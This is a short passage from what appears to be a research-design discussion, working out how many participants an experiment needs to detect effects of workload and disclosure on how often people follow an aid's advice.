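The experiment would need many people. If individual rates of following have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, researchers would need about 125 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of the second task. For the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference between that effect with and without disclosure, they would need about 500, and for a 5-point difference, about 2,000. The 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review averaged about 309 participants, so an experiment of typical size could test each cause separately but would often miss how two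 causes combine. A team with a few hundred participants would do better to use one aid and vary only workload and disclosure.
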